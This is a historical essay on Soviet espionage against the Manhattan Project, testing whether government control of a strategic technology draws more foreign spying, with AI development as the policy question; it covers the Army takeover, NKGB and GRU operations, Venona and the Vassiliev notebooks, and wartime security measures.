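# Soviet Espionage Against the Manhattan Project and the Targeting of State Strategic Programs

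## What was the Manhattan Project, and what does the case test?

The Manhattan Project was the program through which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and gave command to Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), says secrecy was so complete that many workers learned what they were working on from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence still had sources at Los Alamos and several other sites, who passed out secret information while the Army was guarding the work.

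One general claim drawn from that history is that when a government takes control of a strategic technology, it makes the technology a bigger target for foreign spies. If the claim is true, it is an argument against putting the most advanced AI development under direct government control. The Manhattan Project is a good test because the bomb work began in universities and passed to the Army partway through.

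### From the universities to the Army

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. Physicists soon realized that this splitting, called fission, also releases neutrons. Those neutrons might split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and an unchecked chain reaction would be a bomb. News of fission reached the United States within weeks. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt, prompted by a letter from Albert Einstein about possible German work, set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University. In those two years, academic scientists did most of the research in their own laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

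In June 1940 Roosevelt placed the committee under a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, led by the science administrator Vannevar Bush. Bush removed the Army and Navy members and barred foreign-born scientists from membership. American researchers also stopped publishing on uranium, a change that came largely from the scientists themselves, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Secrecy in the field therefore began about two years before the Army took over the work.

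The push to build a weapon came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee estimated in July 1941 that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in roughly two years. Bush, by then head of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development, took the findings to Roosevelt, who approved the effort in January 1942.

A committee of scientists could not build factories, so in June 1942 Bush's office and the War Department divided the work. The Army took construction, materials and site selection, while the civilians kept research. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13 and appointed Groves on September 17. On December 28 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. The Army then took over the remaining research contracts, and by May 1, 1943 the civilian office was, for practical purposes, no longer involved. The Department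 of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* shows how the scale changed, from $0.5 million under Bush's first committee to $14.6 million under his second organization and $2.2 billion under the Army.

The Manhattan Project thus took about eleven months to come under state custody, meaning direct government control of a program's sites, staff, secrets and security. That control was never total, since the Chicago and Berkeley laboratories stayed on their campuses and companies such as DuPont and Monsanto did much of the industrial work under Army contract.

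Most of the work took place at three new sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and built the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts the 1945 population at about 75,000 in Oak Ridge and 6,000 in Los Alamos. Of the older university centers, the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, on December 2, 1942, and the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley developed an electromagnetic method of enriching uranium.

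Britain had its own atomic bomb program, called Tube Alloys. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project* describes how the British, short of resources and worried about German bombing, moved part of it to Canada in 1942 and set up a joint laboratory in Montreal. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to combine the two countries' efforts. British scientists went to work at American sites, including Los Alamos, and the Montreal group's research began moving to Chalk River, Ontario, in 1944. Canada also supplied and processed uranium. After the Quebec agreement, Soviet intelligence officers could seek American bomb secrets in Britain and Canada as well as in the United States.

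### Two materials and two designs

The bomb makers had two possible explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 splits readily but makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight, at great expense. A reactor converts some uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. Either material explodes only when enough of it comes together fast enough to form a critical mass, the amount that keeps a chain reaction going. The gun design, in which a charge fires one piece of material down a barrel into another, suited uranium. In April 1944, as the Department of Energy's *Gun-Type Design* recounts, Emilio Segrè's team found that a plutonium isotope, plutonium-240, gives off neutrons that would start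 the reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos turned to implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core go off simultaneously and squeeze it until it becomes critical. Implosion was much harder to get right, and Los Alamos tested it in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in the Trinity test. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

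### Two Soviet services

The NKGB (People's Commissariat for State Security), a predecessor of the KGB, was the main Soviet agency spying on the project. For some of the war it was part of the NKVD. NKGB officers used the name ENORMOZ, Russian for "enormous", for both the Anglo-American bomb program and their spying on it. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, ran separate sources.

The two services were sometimes interested in the same people. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied a January 1943 message from the NKGB's files. In it, headquarters told one of its officers that "the neighbors", its name for the GRU, had been cultivating Oppenheimer since June 1942 and that his recruitment did not seem possible.

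### The attraction claim

The attraction claim is that state custody itself, beyond the technology's value, leads hostile services to direct more effort at a program. Testing it requires a comparison with the same technology, equally valuable and equally close to working, in private hands. If the Soviet Union would have spied just as hard on a bomb project run by a consortium of universities and chemical companies, the claim is false for this case, however many spies targeted the Army's project.

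The claim concerns targeting, which is the effort an intelligence service makes to get information, rather than how much it gets. A service can try hard and get little or nothing, or it can get information from a source it made no effort to find. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) describes both. The FBI and Army counterintelligence detected and stopped some Soviet attempts to recruit scientists, so those attempts yielded little or nothing. In the summer of 1944, a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, dropped off a package of secret Manhattan Project documents and left. Soviet officers had made no effort to find him beforehand and never learned who he was.

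Most of the project's known spies were volunteer sources, people who offered secrets unprompted, so a list of spies is a poor measure of how hard Moscow was trying. Better measures are the orders from headquarters, the number of officers assigned, and the number of people they approached. For instance, an NKGB plan of August 1943 made ENORMOZ the main priority for officers handling scientific intelligence in Britain and the United States. The distinction between effort and results also matters for policy, because custody could attract more spies and still reduce the number of secrets lost, if it increased protection more than it increased attention.

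### Three other explanations

The simplest alternative to the attraction claim is that the Soviet Union spied on the project because the bomb was valuable. A weapon that could destroy a city was worth stealing no matter who owned it, and the Soviet Union did not have one.

Another candidate is the signal a government sends by committing to a program. Foreign services cannot observe a technology's value directly, especially before anyone has built it, so they judge it by what the other side does. If physicists stop publishing and an army starts buying land and uranium, an outsider can conclude that people with better information expect the weapon to work. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

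The signal explanation overlaps with the attraction claim, and may describe how attraction works, if it works at all. But scientists and a civilian committee were responsible for the American silence that Flerov noticed, and governments can demand the same silence from laboratories they do not run. Evidence that secrecy drew Soviet attention therefore supports the attraction claim only where the secrecy came with custody.

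Access may also help explain why Soviet intelligence targeted the project. The Department of Energy attributes Soviet success mainly to ideological sympathy. Thousands of Americans belonged to the Communist Party. Compared with the general population, more of them had a good education and were likely to get jobs in secret war work, and many physicists had belonged to the party before the war. Access explains the success of the espionage more directly than the choice of target, but a service with a limited number of officers will tend to send them where someone is likely to cooperate.

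The four accounts lead to different expectations:

| If the driver is | Timing | Other targets | Other adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody itself (the attraction claim) | Effort jumps with the Army takeover, by more than technical progress can explain | Private work of equal value and secrecy draws less effort | Other hostile services also turn toward the program after the takeover |
| Value | Effort starts once a service believes a bomb is feasible and grows as the work advances, whoever runs it | Equally valuable private work draws equal effort | Every hostile power that grasps the value tries |
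| Signal | Effort follows visible commitment, such as silence in the journals or a burst of spending | Secret, heavily funded work draws more effort than open work, whether public or private | Any power that can read the signs tries harder |
| Access | Effort rises when a sympathizer gets a useful job | Any workplace with sympathizers draws effort | Powers without sympathizers try less, or try and fail |

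Timing, which seems the clearest of these tests, is hard to interpret because value, visible commitment, the number of potential insiders and state custody all rose together. The Army took over because the work had reached the production stage. In the same months, Fermi's team showed that a chain reaction was possible, spending began to climb toward the billions, and the program started hiring on a huge scale. A surge in Soviet effort during 1943 would therefore fit every row of the table.

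The first word of Anglo-American bomb plans reached Moscow in September 1941, before the takeover, when university scientists still dominated the American effort. Custody therefore cannot have caused Moscow's initial interest, though it could have added to that interest later.

The comparison with other adversaries has a similar weakness. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States and Japan picked up rumors of the project, but neither got a spy inside it. Their failure fits well with access as an explanation of successful espionage. It is much weaker evidence about targeting, because building a general spy network in America is not the same as aiming an effort at the bomb.

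A single case can support or weaken a causal claim, but it cannot measure the size of an effect. We cannot observe how many officers the Soviets would have assigned to the bomb if DuPont, rather than the state, had controlled it. The nearest substitutes are comparisons with private industry, with the British program and with the American program under civilian control after 1946. These can help to show whether heavy targeting required state custody and whether custody plausibly added to it, but not how much it added.

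### The surviving evidence

Most of what historians know about the Soviet side comes from two incomplete bodies of material. One is Venona, a US program that partly decrypted Soviet intelligence cables of the 1940s. The government began releasing the results in 1995. *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks* (Haynes and Klehr, 2009) reports that the codebreakers read only a few thousand cables out of hundreds of thousands, and that chance determined which ones were vulnerable. Many of the decryptions have gaps, and even the complete ones are terse. An operation's absence from Venona is therefore very weak evidence that it never happened.

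The other source is the Vassiliev notebooks. In the 1990s Russia's foreign intelligence service let Vassiliev, by then a journalist, read old files for a planned series of books. Haynes and Klehr date his access from early 1994 to early 1996, though the translated notebooks are dated 1993–1996. He could not make photocopies, so he copied and summarized the files by hand, filling 1,115 pages. On the bomb, he saw the first volume of the ENORMOZ file, which runs to the end of 1945. The files are closed again, so outside historians cannot check his notes against them.

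There are still good reasons to trust Vassiliev's notes. They contain some of the cables that Venona only partly decrypted, including the missing passages. They also identify people behind cover names that Western investigators never solved, and those people's lives match the details in the cables. Haynes and Klehr are not disinterested judges, since they wrote a book with Vassiliev, but both sets of documents are public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

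A faithful copy of a file can still contain a mistaken report. In the spring of 1942, an NKGB officer in New York passed on a claim that the American bomb might have a blast radius of hundreds of miles, and headquarters replied that the account exaggerated what the Americans had achieved. Such errors matter less when studying targeting, because an order from Moscow is good evidence of what Moscow wanted even when its information was wrong. A more serious limit is that a file about the bomb, read alone, doesn't show how much effort the NKGB was putting into everything else.

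Most GRU files remain unavailable. Venona includes some GRU cables, and the NKGB's papers contain a few traces of GRU activity, such as the line about Oppenheimer. Any estimate of the total Soviet effort based on public records is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

Memoirs by Soviet intelligence officers need the most caution. In the early 1990s, retired KGB men wrote of a spy at Los Alamos called "Perseus". In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) conclude that Soviet and then Russian intelligence invented him to protect Theodore Hall, a real Los Alamos spy who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. Before 1995, the public knew of two Soviet spies at the laboratory. Venona added Hall, and Klehr and Haynes found a fourth, Oscar Seborer, in FBI files released in 2011, so four is best read as a minimum.

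## Why did Soviet intelligence start looking for the bomb?

Soviet intelligence began collecting information on the bomb in the second half of 1941, when sources in Britain reported that the British government was taking a uranium weapon seriously. The US Army was not yet involved in the work. Over the next four years Moscow sent many orders, questions and reprimands to its officers abroad, and these show fairly well what it wanted and when it began to want more.

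### Soviet physics before the first reports

Soviet physicists learned without the help of spies that uranium might explode. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, describe how Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a self-sustaining chain reaction in 1940. That July, the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission to coordinate research and develop ways to enrich uranium. Some scientists were already thinking about weapons. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the military to take up atomic energy, basing his case on recent papers, most of them published abroad.

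Soviet nuclear research largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Some of the Leningrad physicists moved to Kazan, and many went to the front. Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the Soviet bomb project, spent that autumn protecting warships in the Black Sea from magnetic mines. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the assumption until then had been that nobody could develop a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. The idea of a bomb was familiar in Moscow, but Soviet leaders had no reason yet to think that anyone would finish one soon.

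### The British papers

Soviet intelligence started looking for the bomb because of news from London, where ministers and their staffs had received the MAUD Committee's estimate that a bomb was two years away. The Department of Energy dates the first report to reach Soviet intelligence to September and considers John Cairncross the likely source. Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a member of the government who joined some of the discussions of the MAUD report. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, sent a similar report at about the same time. Both men belonged to the "Cambridge Five" group of Soviet agents.

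Cairncross denied in 1993 that he had passed on this information, but NKGB papers make the denial hard to accept. In August 1945 Pavel Fitin, the NKGB's foreign intelligence chief, credited the first ENORMOZ materials to a source with the cover name "Liszt", whom Vassiliev identified as Cairncross. Fitin dated them to the end of 1941 and described them as secret documents on the science and the British government's steps to organize the work.

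Fitin was writing four years later and wanted credit for his service, so the earlier entries are better evidence. In November 1941 headquarters turned to Liszt to check a report about uranium. A year later it asked London what Liszt could still get from his previous workplace. That fits Cairncross, who left Hankey for the codebreaking center at Bletchley Park in August 1942, according to Coldspur's blog post *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*. The Jamestown Foundation also reported on a book by Nigel West and former KGB officer Oleg Tsarev that drew on unpublished Soviet files. The book says Cairncross handed over a report at the end of 1941 on a government uranium committee that Hankey chaired. All of this evidence against Cairncross comes from Soviet archives, though from different documents.

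The GRU may have heard first. On August 10, 1941, its London station cabled Moscow about a meeting that involved the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who later spied at Los Alamos. The translation in the CIA's *Selected Venona Messages* has many gaps, but the legible parts mention Birmingham (where Fuchs worked), a plan to send material to Canada for industrial production, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, and tons of dynamite. American codebreakers called the cable a "probable" reference to the atomic project. The Army created its Manhattan Engineer District a year later.

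Coldspur claims that Moscow sent a questionnaire on atomic weapons in the summer of 1941, and that Cairncross began copying documents in response. If so, Soviet interest came before the British leak and partly caused it. But the earliest list of questions in Vassiliev's notes dates from April 1942, and the claim needs a document to support it.

### Two leads from Columbia

The ENORMOZ file opens with a cable from New York, dated November 24, 1941, about Harold Urey, a Columbia University chemist working on uranium. An acquaintance of Urey's chief assistant had told the NKGB that Urey and two other professors were in London, developing an explosive of enormous power. They were supposedly trying to adjust its strength so that the plane dropping it would have time to fly more than 200 miles away.

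Headquarters guessed that the substance was uranium-235, which suggests that it had already taken in the British reports. It asked London to check, and London replied in December that Urey and a colleague, George Pegram, had come in November in connection with uranium-235 and had since gone home. Liszt could not find out why they had come.

The second lead also began with gossip. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemistry instructor at Columbia, was walking a Communist friend to the subway. The friend was also an NKGB courier. Hiskey asked him to imagine a bomb that could destroy the whole city. When the friend scoffed, Hiskey grew angry and told him much more, including an exaggerated claim about the blast radius. He then regretted it and swore the friend to secrecy.

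On April 5 headquarters told New York that the military use of uranium was "of great interest to us" and listed what it needed to know:

1. how the Americans separated uranium-235, in the laboratory and in the factory
2. how far research on a bomb had come
3. who was developing the bomb's casing, and where
4. how to detonate it
5. how to protect workers from radioactivity
6. what the Germans were doing, and whether they were ahead
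7. how far the laboratory work had reached industry

Soviet intelligence asked these questions to work out whether a bomb was practical. None of them concerned which branch of the American government was in charge. Moscow had a fairly complete list of the technical information it wanted four months before the Army created the Manhattan District.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgii Flerov reached the same conclusion in the same month without any secret information. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, so he knew what other physicists in the field ought to be publishing. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he came across some recent foreign journals and saw that the articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared.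 He inferred that Western scientists were building a nuclear weapon in secret. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research and make a bomb.

Flerov was right that the Americans were working on a bomb, but the journals' silence was weaker evidence than he thought. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the disappearance of atomic papers to the end of 1940. At that time the United States had no project to build a bomb, only a civilian committee paying for research and a group of physicists who did not want to help Germany. Roosevelt approved a full effort more than a year later. Anyone who inferred an American bomb project from the missing papers at the start of 1941 would have been wrong.

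Flerov's letter cannot have started the spying, because by then the NKGB had been receiving British information for about seven months. He wrote it to argue for Soviet research, and even that argument apparently needed support from other evidence, since Scientific Russia dates his recall from the front to 1943, when intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

### The Soviet project becomes a customer

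On September 28, 1942, the State Defense Committee, Stalin's wartime cabinet, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and report by April 1, 1943, on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The Wilson Center has the text under the English title *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), which misidentifies the committee as Ukrainian. The committee wanted a special laboratory to study the atomic nucleus, equipment to separate uranium-235 by heat, and a centrifuge, which spins a gas or liquid to separate heavier particles from lighter ones.

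The Army had appointed Groves eleven days before the decree. No message from 1942 in Vassiliev's notes on the file mentions the Army's new district, although the dates suggest a connection. The decree also dealt only with Soviet research and gave no orders to spies. Its full text went to politicians, scientists and administrators.

On November 28, headquarters told its London officer to take immediate measures to get more information on uranium because the Soviet leadership was interested and intended to make a decision of national importance. It asked for the past year's experiments and results, military applications and, in particular, progress in building "the plant". This order is the clearest example in the file of Moscow explaining why it wanted more information.

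Soviet requests for intelligence then produced reports that prompted further requests. In January 1943 an officer in London first met a source called "Eric", who worked on the British project in a Cambridge laboratory. Eric told the NKGB that the Americans were well ahead, and he could see the bulletins they sent to Britain. By July headquarters was telling New York that it knew of a lot of work in the United States and wanted a source placed inside it.

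In mid-1943 Kurchatov, who ran the new laboratory, told Mikhail Pervukhin, the senior government official responsible for the project, that 237 intelligence documents on producing plutonium and enriched uranium were of great value. In October 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence service gave the state nuclear company declassified papers that included a 14-page Kurchatov memorandum relevant to the choice of enrichment methods, according to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025).

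On August 11, 1943, the NKGB made ENORMOZ the main priority for its science officers in Britain and the United States. By then it had a laboratory that wanted the material, a physicist who vouched for it, and a source who said that the best of it was American. The same day, Fitin wrote to his minister, Vsevolod Merkulov, asking that the NKGB take over the GRU's atomic sources. He complained that the GRU was pursuing the same small circle of scientists, including Oppenheimer, and that the duplication wasted time and could expose both services.

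Fitin said the subject mattered because the work in Britain and the United States was intensive and expanding, many leading physicists were involved, and it would affect the whole economy after the war. He treated the bomb as one application among several. The passages Vassiliev copied contain nothing about the Army.

### Did the effort grow after the Army took over?

The table sets the Soviet steps beside those by which the two governments took control.

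| Date | American and British control | Soviet collection and research |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 1940 | Roosevelt puts uranium research under a civilian defense committee | Academy of Sciences sets up its Uranium Commission |
| July–September 1941 | MAUD Committee judges a bomb feasible | GRU cable about Fuchs (August 10); British reports reach the NKGB (September) |
| Autumn 1941 | Britain sets up Tube Alloys, a government organization for the bomb work | ENORMOZ file opens with a lead from Columbia (November 24) |
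| January–April 1942 | Roosevelt approves the American effort; civilians run it | Headquarters sends New York seven questions (April 5); Flerov writes to Stalin |
| June–September 1942 | Army joins the work (June), creates its district (August 13) and appoints Groves (September 17) | State Defense Committee orders uranium research to resume (September 28) |
| November–December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants (December 28) | Headquarters orders London to get more on uranium (November 28) |
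| May–August 1943 | Army controls the research contracts (May 1); Quebec agreement (August) | NKGB makes ENORMOZ the main priority for its science officers (August 11) |
| February 1944 | Army runs Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | NKGB orders agents placed near both sites |
| August–autumn 1945 | United States uses two bombs | Stalin puts Beria over all atomic intelligence; NKGB plans new stations |

Soviet intelligence began looking for the bomb before the U.S. Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, so the Army's project cannot have prompted the search. By then, Moscow already had reports from Britain, a file and a list of questions. But those early reports did concern government programs. Britain's bomb work had official backing, and an American civilian agency was paying for the research at Columbia. Looser government involvement may therefore have mattered from the start.

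In February 1944 two senior NKGB officers told Merkulov that the service had begun its work on ENORMOZ at the end of 1941, after agents reported that Britain and the United States were committing major scientific and material resources to a uranium bomb. Their account fits the explanation that the size of the Allied effort signalled the bomb's importance. It also fits the explanation that the bomb was a target because of its value as a weapon, since the officers mentioned its enormous destructive power. Both reasons could apply whether or not an army ran the laboratories.

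Collection grew after 1942. The February 1944 report listed four people through whom the NKGB was working on the American and British programs, one of whom was supplying information without knowing where it went. It also named further targets, including Oppenheimer and his brother Frank. For the first time in Vassiliev's notes, the Army's new sites appear as places to penetrate. Officers were to plant agents in Knoxville, near Oak Ridge, in a ring of cities that included Nashville and Lexington, both well over a hundred miles away, and in small towns around Santa Fe.

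This is the best evidence for the attraction claim in the wartime orders, but it is weak. The stated aims were to follow the construction of the plant, learn the industrial process and cover the experiments in New Mexico. The NKGB went to Tennessee because the work had gone there. It had reacted the same way in October 1943, when it heard that Hiskey was moving to Chicago and decided it needed someone at the university, which had a campus laboratory under Army contract. Its stated reasons for pursuing Oppenheimer are also consistent with choosing targets for their value and accessibility. They were the importance of his work, his supposed secret membership in the Communist Party and his friendliness toward the Soviet Union.

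It isn't clear how much the NKGB knew about who was in charge of Los Alamos. The earliest explicit statement in the notes that the War Department ran the laboratory comes from the physicist Theodore Hall, who told a Soviet contact in October 1944, eight months after the laboratory was put on the target list. Fuchs or the GRU could have reported it earlier, and the NKGB's habit of calling Los Alamos a "camp" suggests that it suspected something military. Still, if Army control had been a large part of the attraction, the orders ought to mention it.

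Staffing is the hardest measure to reconcile with the claim that the Army's takeover drew Soviet intelligence in, because the NKGB would then surely have found someone to cover the atomic sites in the western states. It had a scientific and technical sub-station in New York under Leonid Kvasnikov, to whom Moscow had passed the first report on Hiskey, but that office covered all of science and industry. In November 1944, a plan that Fitin approved described intelligence work in the United States as going badly. Most of what Moscow knew about the United States was coming from London, and New York had recruited one agent for ENORMOZ since the work began, a man with limited access who did not know whom he was helping. In the western states, where Hanford and Berkeley were located, the NKGB had done no scientific intelligence since the start of 1944 because it had no officer there whom it could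 trust with the job.

The big increase in effort came after August 1945. Headquarters learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American general's press conference and reprimanded the New York station for its silence. Fitin told Merkulov that the use of the bomb put ENORMOZ at the forefront of Soviet intelligence work. An August 20 decree, published by the Wilson Center, gave Lavrenti Beria, the head of the NKVD and one of Stalin's closest deputies, authority over all NKGB and military intelligence work on the bomb. That autumn the NKGB planned new scientific stations with two officers each in San Francisco, Canada and France, and five in Germany. It also wanted to recruit five physicists and chemists to its atomic department and send 15 young scientists to study abroad.

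That summer, everyone learned that the bomb worked. The Army still controlled the American program, as it had for three years.

### Weak support at home

The Soviet Union's own bomb project did not prosper, which suggests that Moscow did not consider the bomb so valuable. Beria had doubted the intelligence reports from the beginning. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that in 1941 Beria thought they were more than likely a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end.

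The 1942 decree brought little money or urgency. The Wilson Center's *Report of Secretariat of Council of People's Commissars of USSR* (1943), which officials prepared in February 1943 for Stalin's deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov, shows that the Academy had its laboratory by then, but almost nothing else was on schedule. The heat-separation equipment existed only as a design. The centrifuge plans had reached the factory about two months late. Two lathes had not arrived because the Academy had not sent in the order form. In 1944 the laboratory had a total staff of 100, including support workers, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues.

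Kurchatov had lost patience by September 29, 1944, when he wrote to Beria (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program, to Lavrenti Beria*, 1944). He said that other countries had gathered scientific and engineering power for nuclear work on a scale never seen before, while the Soviet situation, despite improvements, remained "completely unsatisfactory". He asked for an effort worthy of a great state. A year later, the NKGB made a similar complaint about Kurchatov's own laboratory, which had made little use of as many as 3,000 pages of the NKGB's stolen material.

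This record complicates the value explanation. The leadership had access to reports of huge American spending for years but did not spend on a similar scale until after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One explanation is that the Soviet Union was fighting for survival in 1943, and a few intelligence officers in London and New York cost far less than an enrichment plant, which made spying a sensible hedge for a government that wasn't yet convinced about the bomb.

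The same record counts more strongly against the idea that states cannot resist a technology once a foreign state commits to it. American spending grew from thousands of dollars to billions, and the U.S. Army took over the project. Soviet physicists and intelligence officers noticed the scale and pressed for a larger Soviet effort, but the people who controlled the budget mostly did not listen.

### Leaks through government offices

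State involvement did harm secrecy in another way, because it meant more people read about the bomb. A government cannot decide whether to fund a bomb without telling ministers what it is, and their secretaries see the papers too. Even if the scientists on the MAUD Committee were discreet, their findings passed through an office where Cairncross worked.

The Jamestown Foundation notes that Soviet intelligence had recruited him before the war, so he was already in place when the atomic papers reached him. The Soviets had targeted the British state for years for ordinary political reasons, and bringing the bomb into its offices moved the secret closer to existing spies. Moscow needed no extra effort, so this effect on access and losses is separate from the attraction claim.

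Official papers were also better intelligence than campus gossip. Stories from Columbia described blast zones hundreds of miles wide. Fitin described Cairncross's material as containing secret documents on the science and the government's plans. A privately owned project might have kept such papers inside a company for longer, though in wartime it would still have had to explain itself to officials to get money and materials.

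The Americans sent technical reports to Britain as part of an exchange, and Eric could read them in Cambridge. When a colleague left for Canada in 1944 and lent him the key to the library that held the reports, the NKGB copied the key. As a result, most of Moscow's information about the American program came from London.

In June 1945 the Soviet Academy of Sciences invited foreign scientists to its 220th anniversary, and the NKGB planned to use the excursions and entertainments to get to know them. It was especially interested in Fermi and two other leaders of the American atomic work. Churchill stopped eight British scientists from going. Guy Burgess, another of the Cambridge spies, passed this on to the NKGB, along with a British fear that the hosts would get the guests drunk to extract military secrets. No American or British atomic scientist came. NKGB headquarters, which already had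 sources inside Los Alamos, took their absence as further confirmation of how much the two governments cared about the bomb.

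## How did the Army guard the project?

The Army inherited its main security rules from the civilians who ran the bomb work before it. When uranium research came under the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940, the committee adopted rules like those of the Army and Navy because it expected to work mostly for them. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* lists three requirements for the committee's groups: classifying sensitive material, getting security clearances for all employees, and practicing strict compartmentalization, which meant limiting each worker to the information needed for their task.

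This was enough for a few university laboratories, but by the spring of 1942 the project was signing contracts with industrial firms and would soon need tens of thousands of workers. Its leaders chose the Army partly because they thought no other organization could keep a secret as well in wartime. The Army brought far more investigators and could do things a university could not, such as fencing off a town, reading residents' mail and ordering a suspect to a distant base.

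### An intelligence service inside the project

Army intelligence, Navy intelligence and the FBI agreed in February 1942 on who would investigate whom. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *German Espionage Ring Captured*, the Army was responsible for espionage, sabotage and subversion cases within the military establishment, including its civilian employees and anyone under military control. The Army also covered much of the munitions industry. Under this arrangement, the Army would generally investigate a chemist in an Army-run laboratory, while the FBI would investigate a Soviet officer he met after work.

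Groves wanted investigators who answered to him. The head of Army intelligence, George Strong, gave the project to John Lansdale, a major who had been a lawyer in civilian life. Lansdale asked each of the Army's regional commands to pick an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the commanding general. Lansdale's own group, the Investigation Review Branch, worked in the Pentagon, but in practice it took its orders from Groves.

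During 1943 the Manhattan District also built up its own counterintelligence detachment, which eventually had eleven branch offices between New York and Pasadena. When the War Department decided to transfer domestic counterintelligence to other parts of the Army from January 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the district to keep it. The district's new security chief, William Parsons, then took another 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's pool of counterintelligence staff.

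### Clearing people the project could not spare

Employees went through a routine background check. Investigators looked further into anyone whose first check was worrying or incomplete, typically scientists who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. Because trained scientists were scarce, a bad report did not automatically disqualify someone. Project leaders weighed the risk against what the person could contribute. Groves later wrote that every clearance decision had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

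The best-known waiver went to Oppenheimer. He had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. In June 1943 Boris Pash, the counterintelligence chief of the Army's Western Defense Command, concluded that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him or training a deputy who could take over, but he preferred to keep Oppenheimer and warn him that the government knew about his associations. He also proposed giving Oppenheimer two bodyguards, supposedly to protect him from Axis violence but actually to keep a check on him. Pash thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation and the honor he stood to win.

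In July 1943 Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what his files contained, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Four years later Groves told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for security would have agreed to the clearance. His decision seems to have been sound, since the NKGB still listed Oppenheimer as someone to recruit in February 1944.

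Clarence Hiskey, the chemist whose remarks about a bomb, made on the way to the subway, reached Moscow in 1942, was a greater security risk. According to Klehr and Haynes (2023) in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, the FBI had heard in 1941 that he was a Communist. Former professors described him to Army investigators as "an out-and-out Red". Even so, he worked on secret research at Columbia and then in Chicago.

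### Compartmentalization and the exception at Los Alamos

The civilians had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, but the Army extended it to almost everything. Plant designers had to break up blueprints so that no single recipient could see what the whole was for. Firms could not assemble a piece of equipment in the same place they made it. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could work out the purpose from the quantities.

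Groves also controlled contact between sites. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel from one to another without his permission. In June 1943 he agreed with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, that their two laboratories would share only information that helped the work at both. The agreement named who could take part and ruled out several subjects, including production reactors and the timetable. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

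Inside Los Alamos the rules were looser. Oppenheimer insisted that his scientists could not solve hard problems without weekly meetings to discuss one another's work, and Groves tolerated this as long as they kept the discussions inside the laboratory. That made Los Alamos a much better place to spy than a plant in Tennessee, because a physicist there could learn how the parts of the weapon fitted together.

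Many scientists thought compartmentalization did more harm than good. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month and compared working under the policy to having three hands tied behind one's back. Leo Szilard, one of the Chicago physicists, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had hidden that the project could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". Nobody can check his estimate, and he was among the policy's fiercest opponents. But Compton also worried during the war that the limits were too tight, as did Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser. The exception at Los Alamos suggests that Groves knew the policy did some harm.

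### Fences, letters and false electricians

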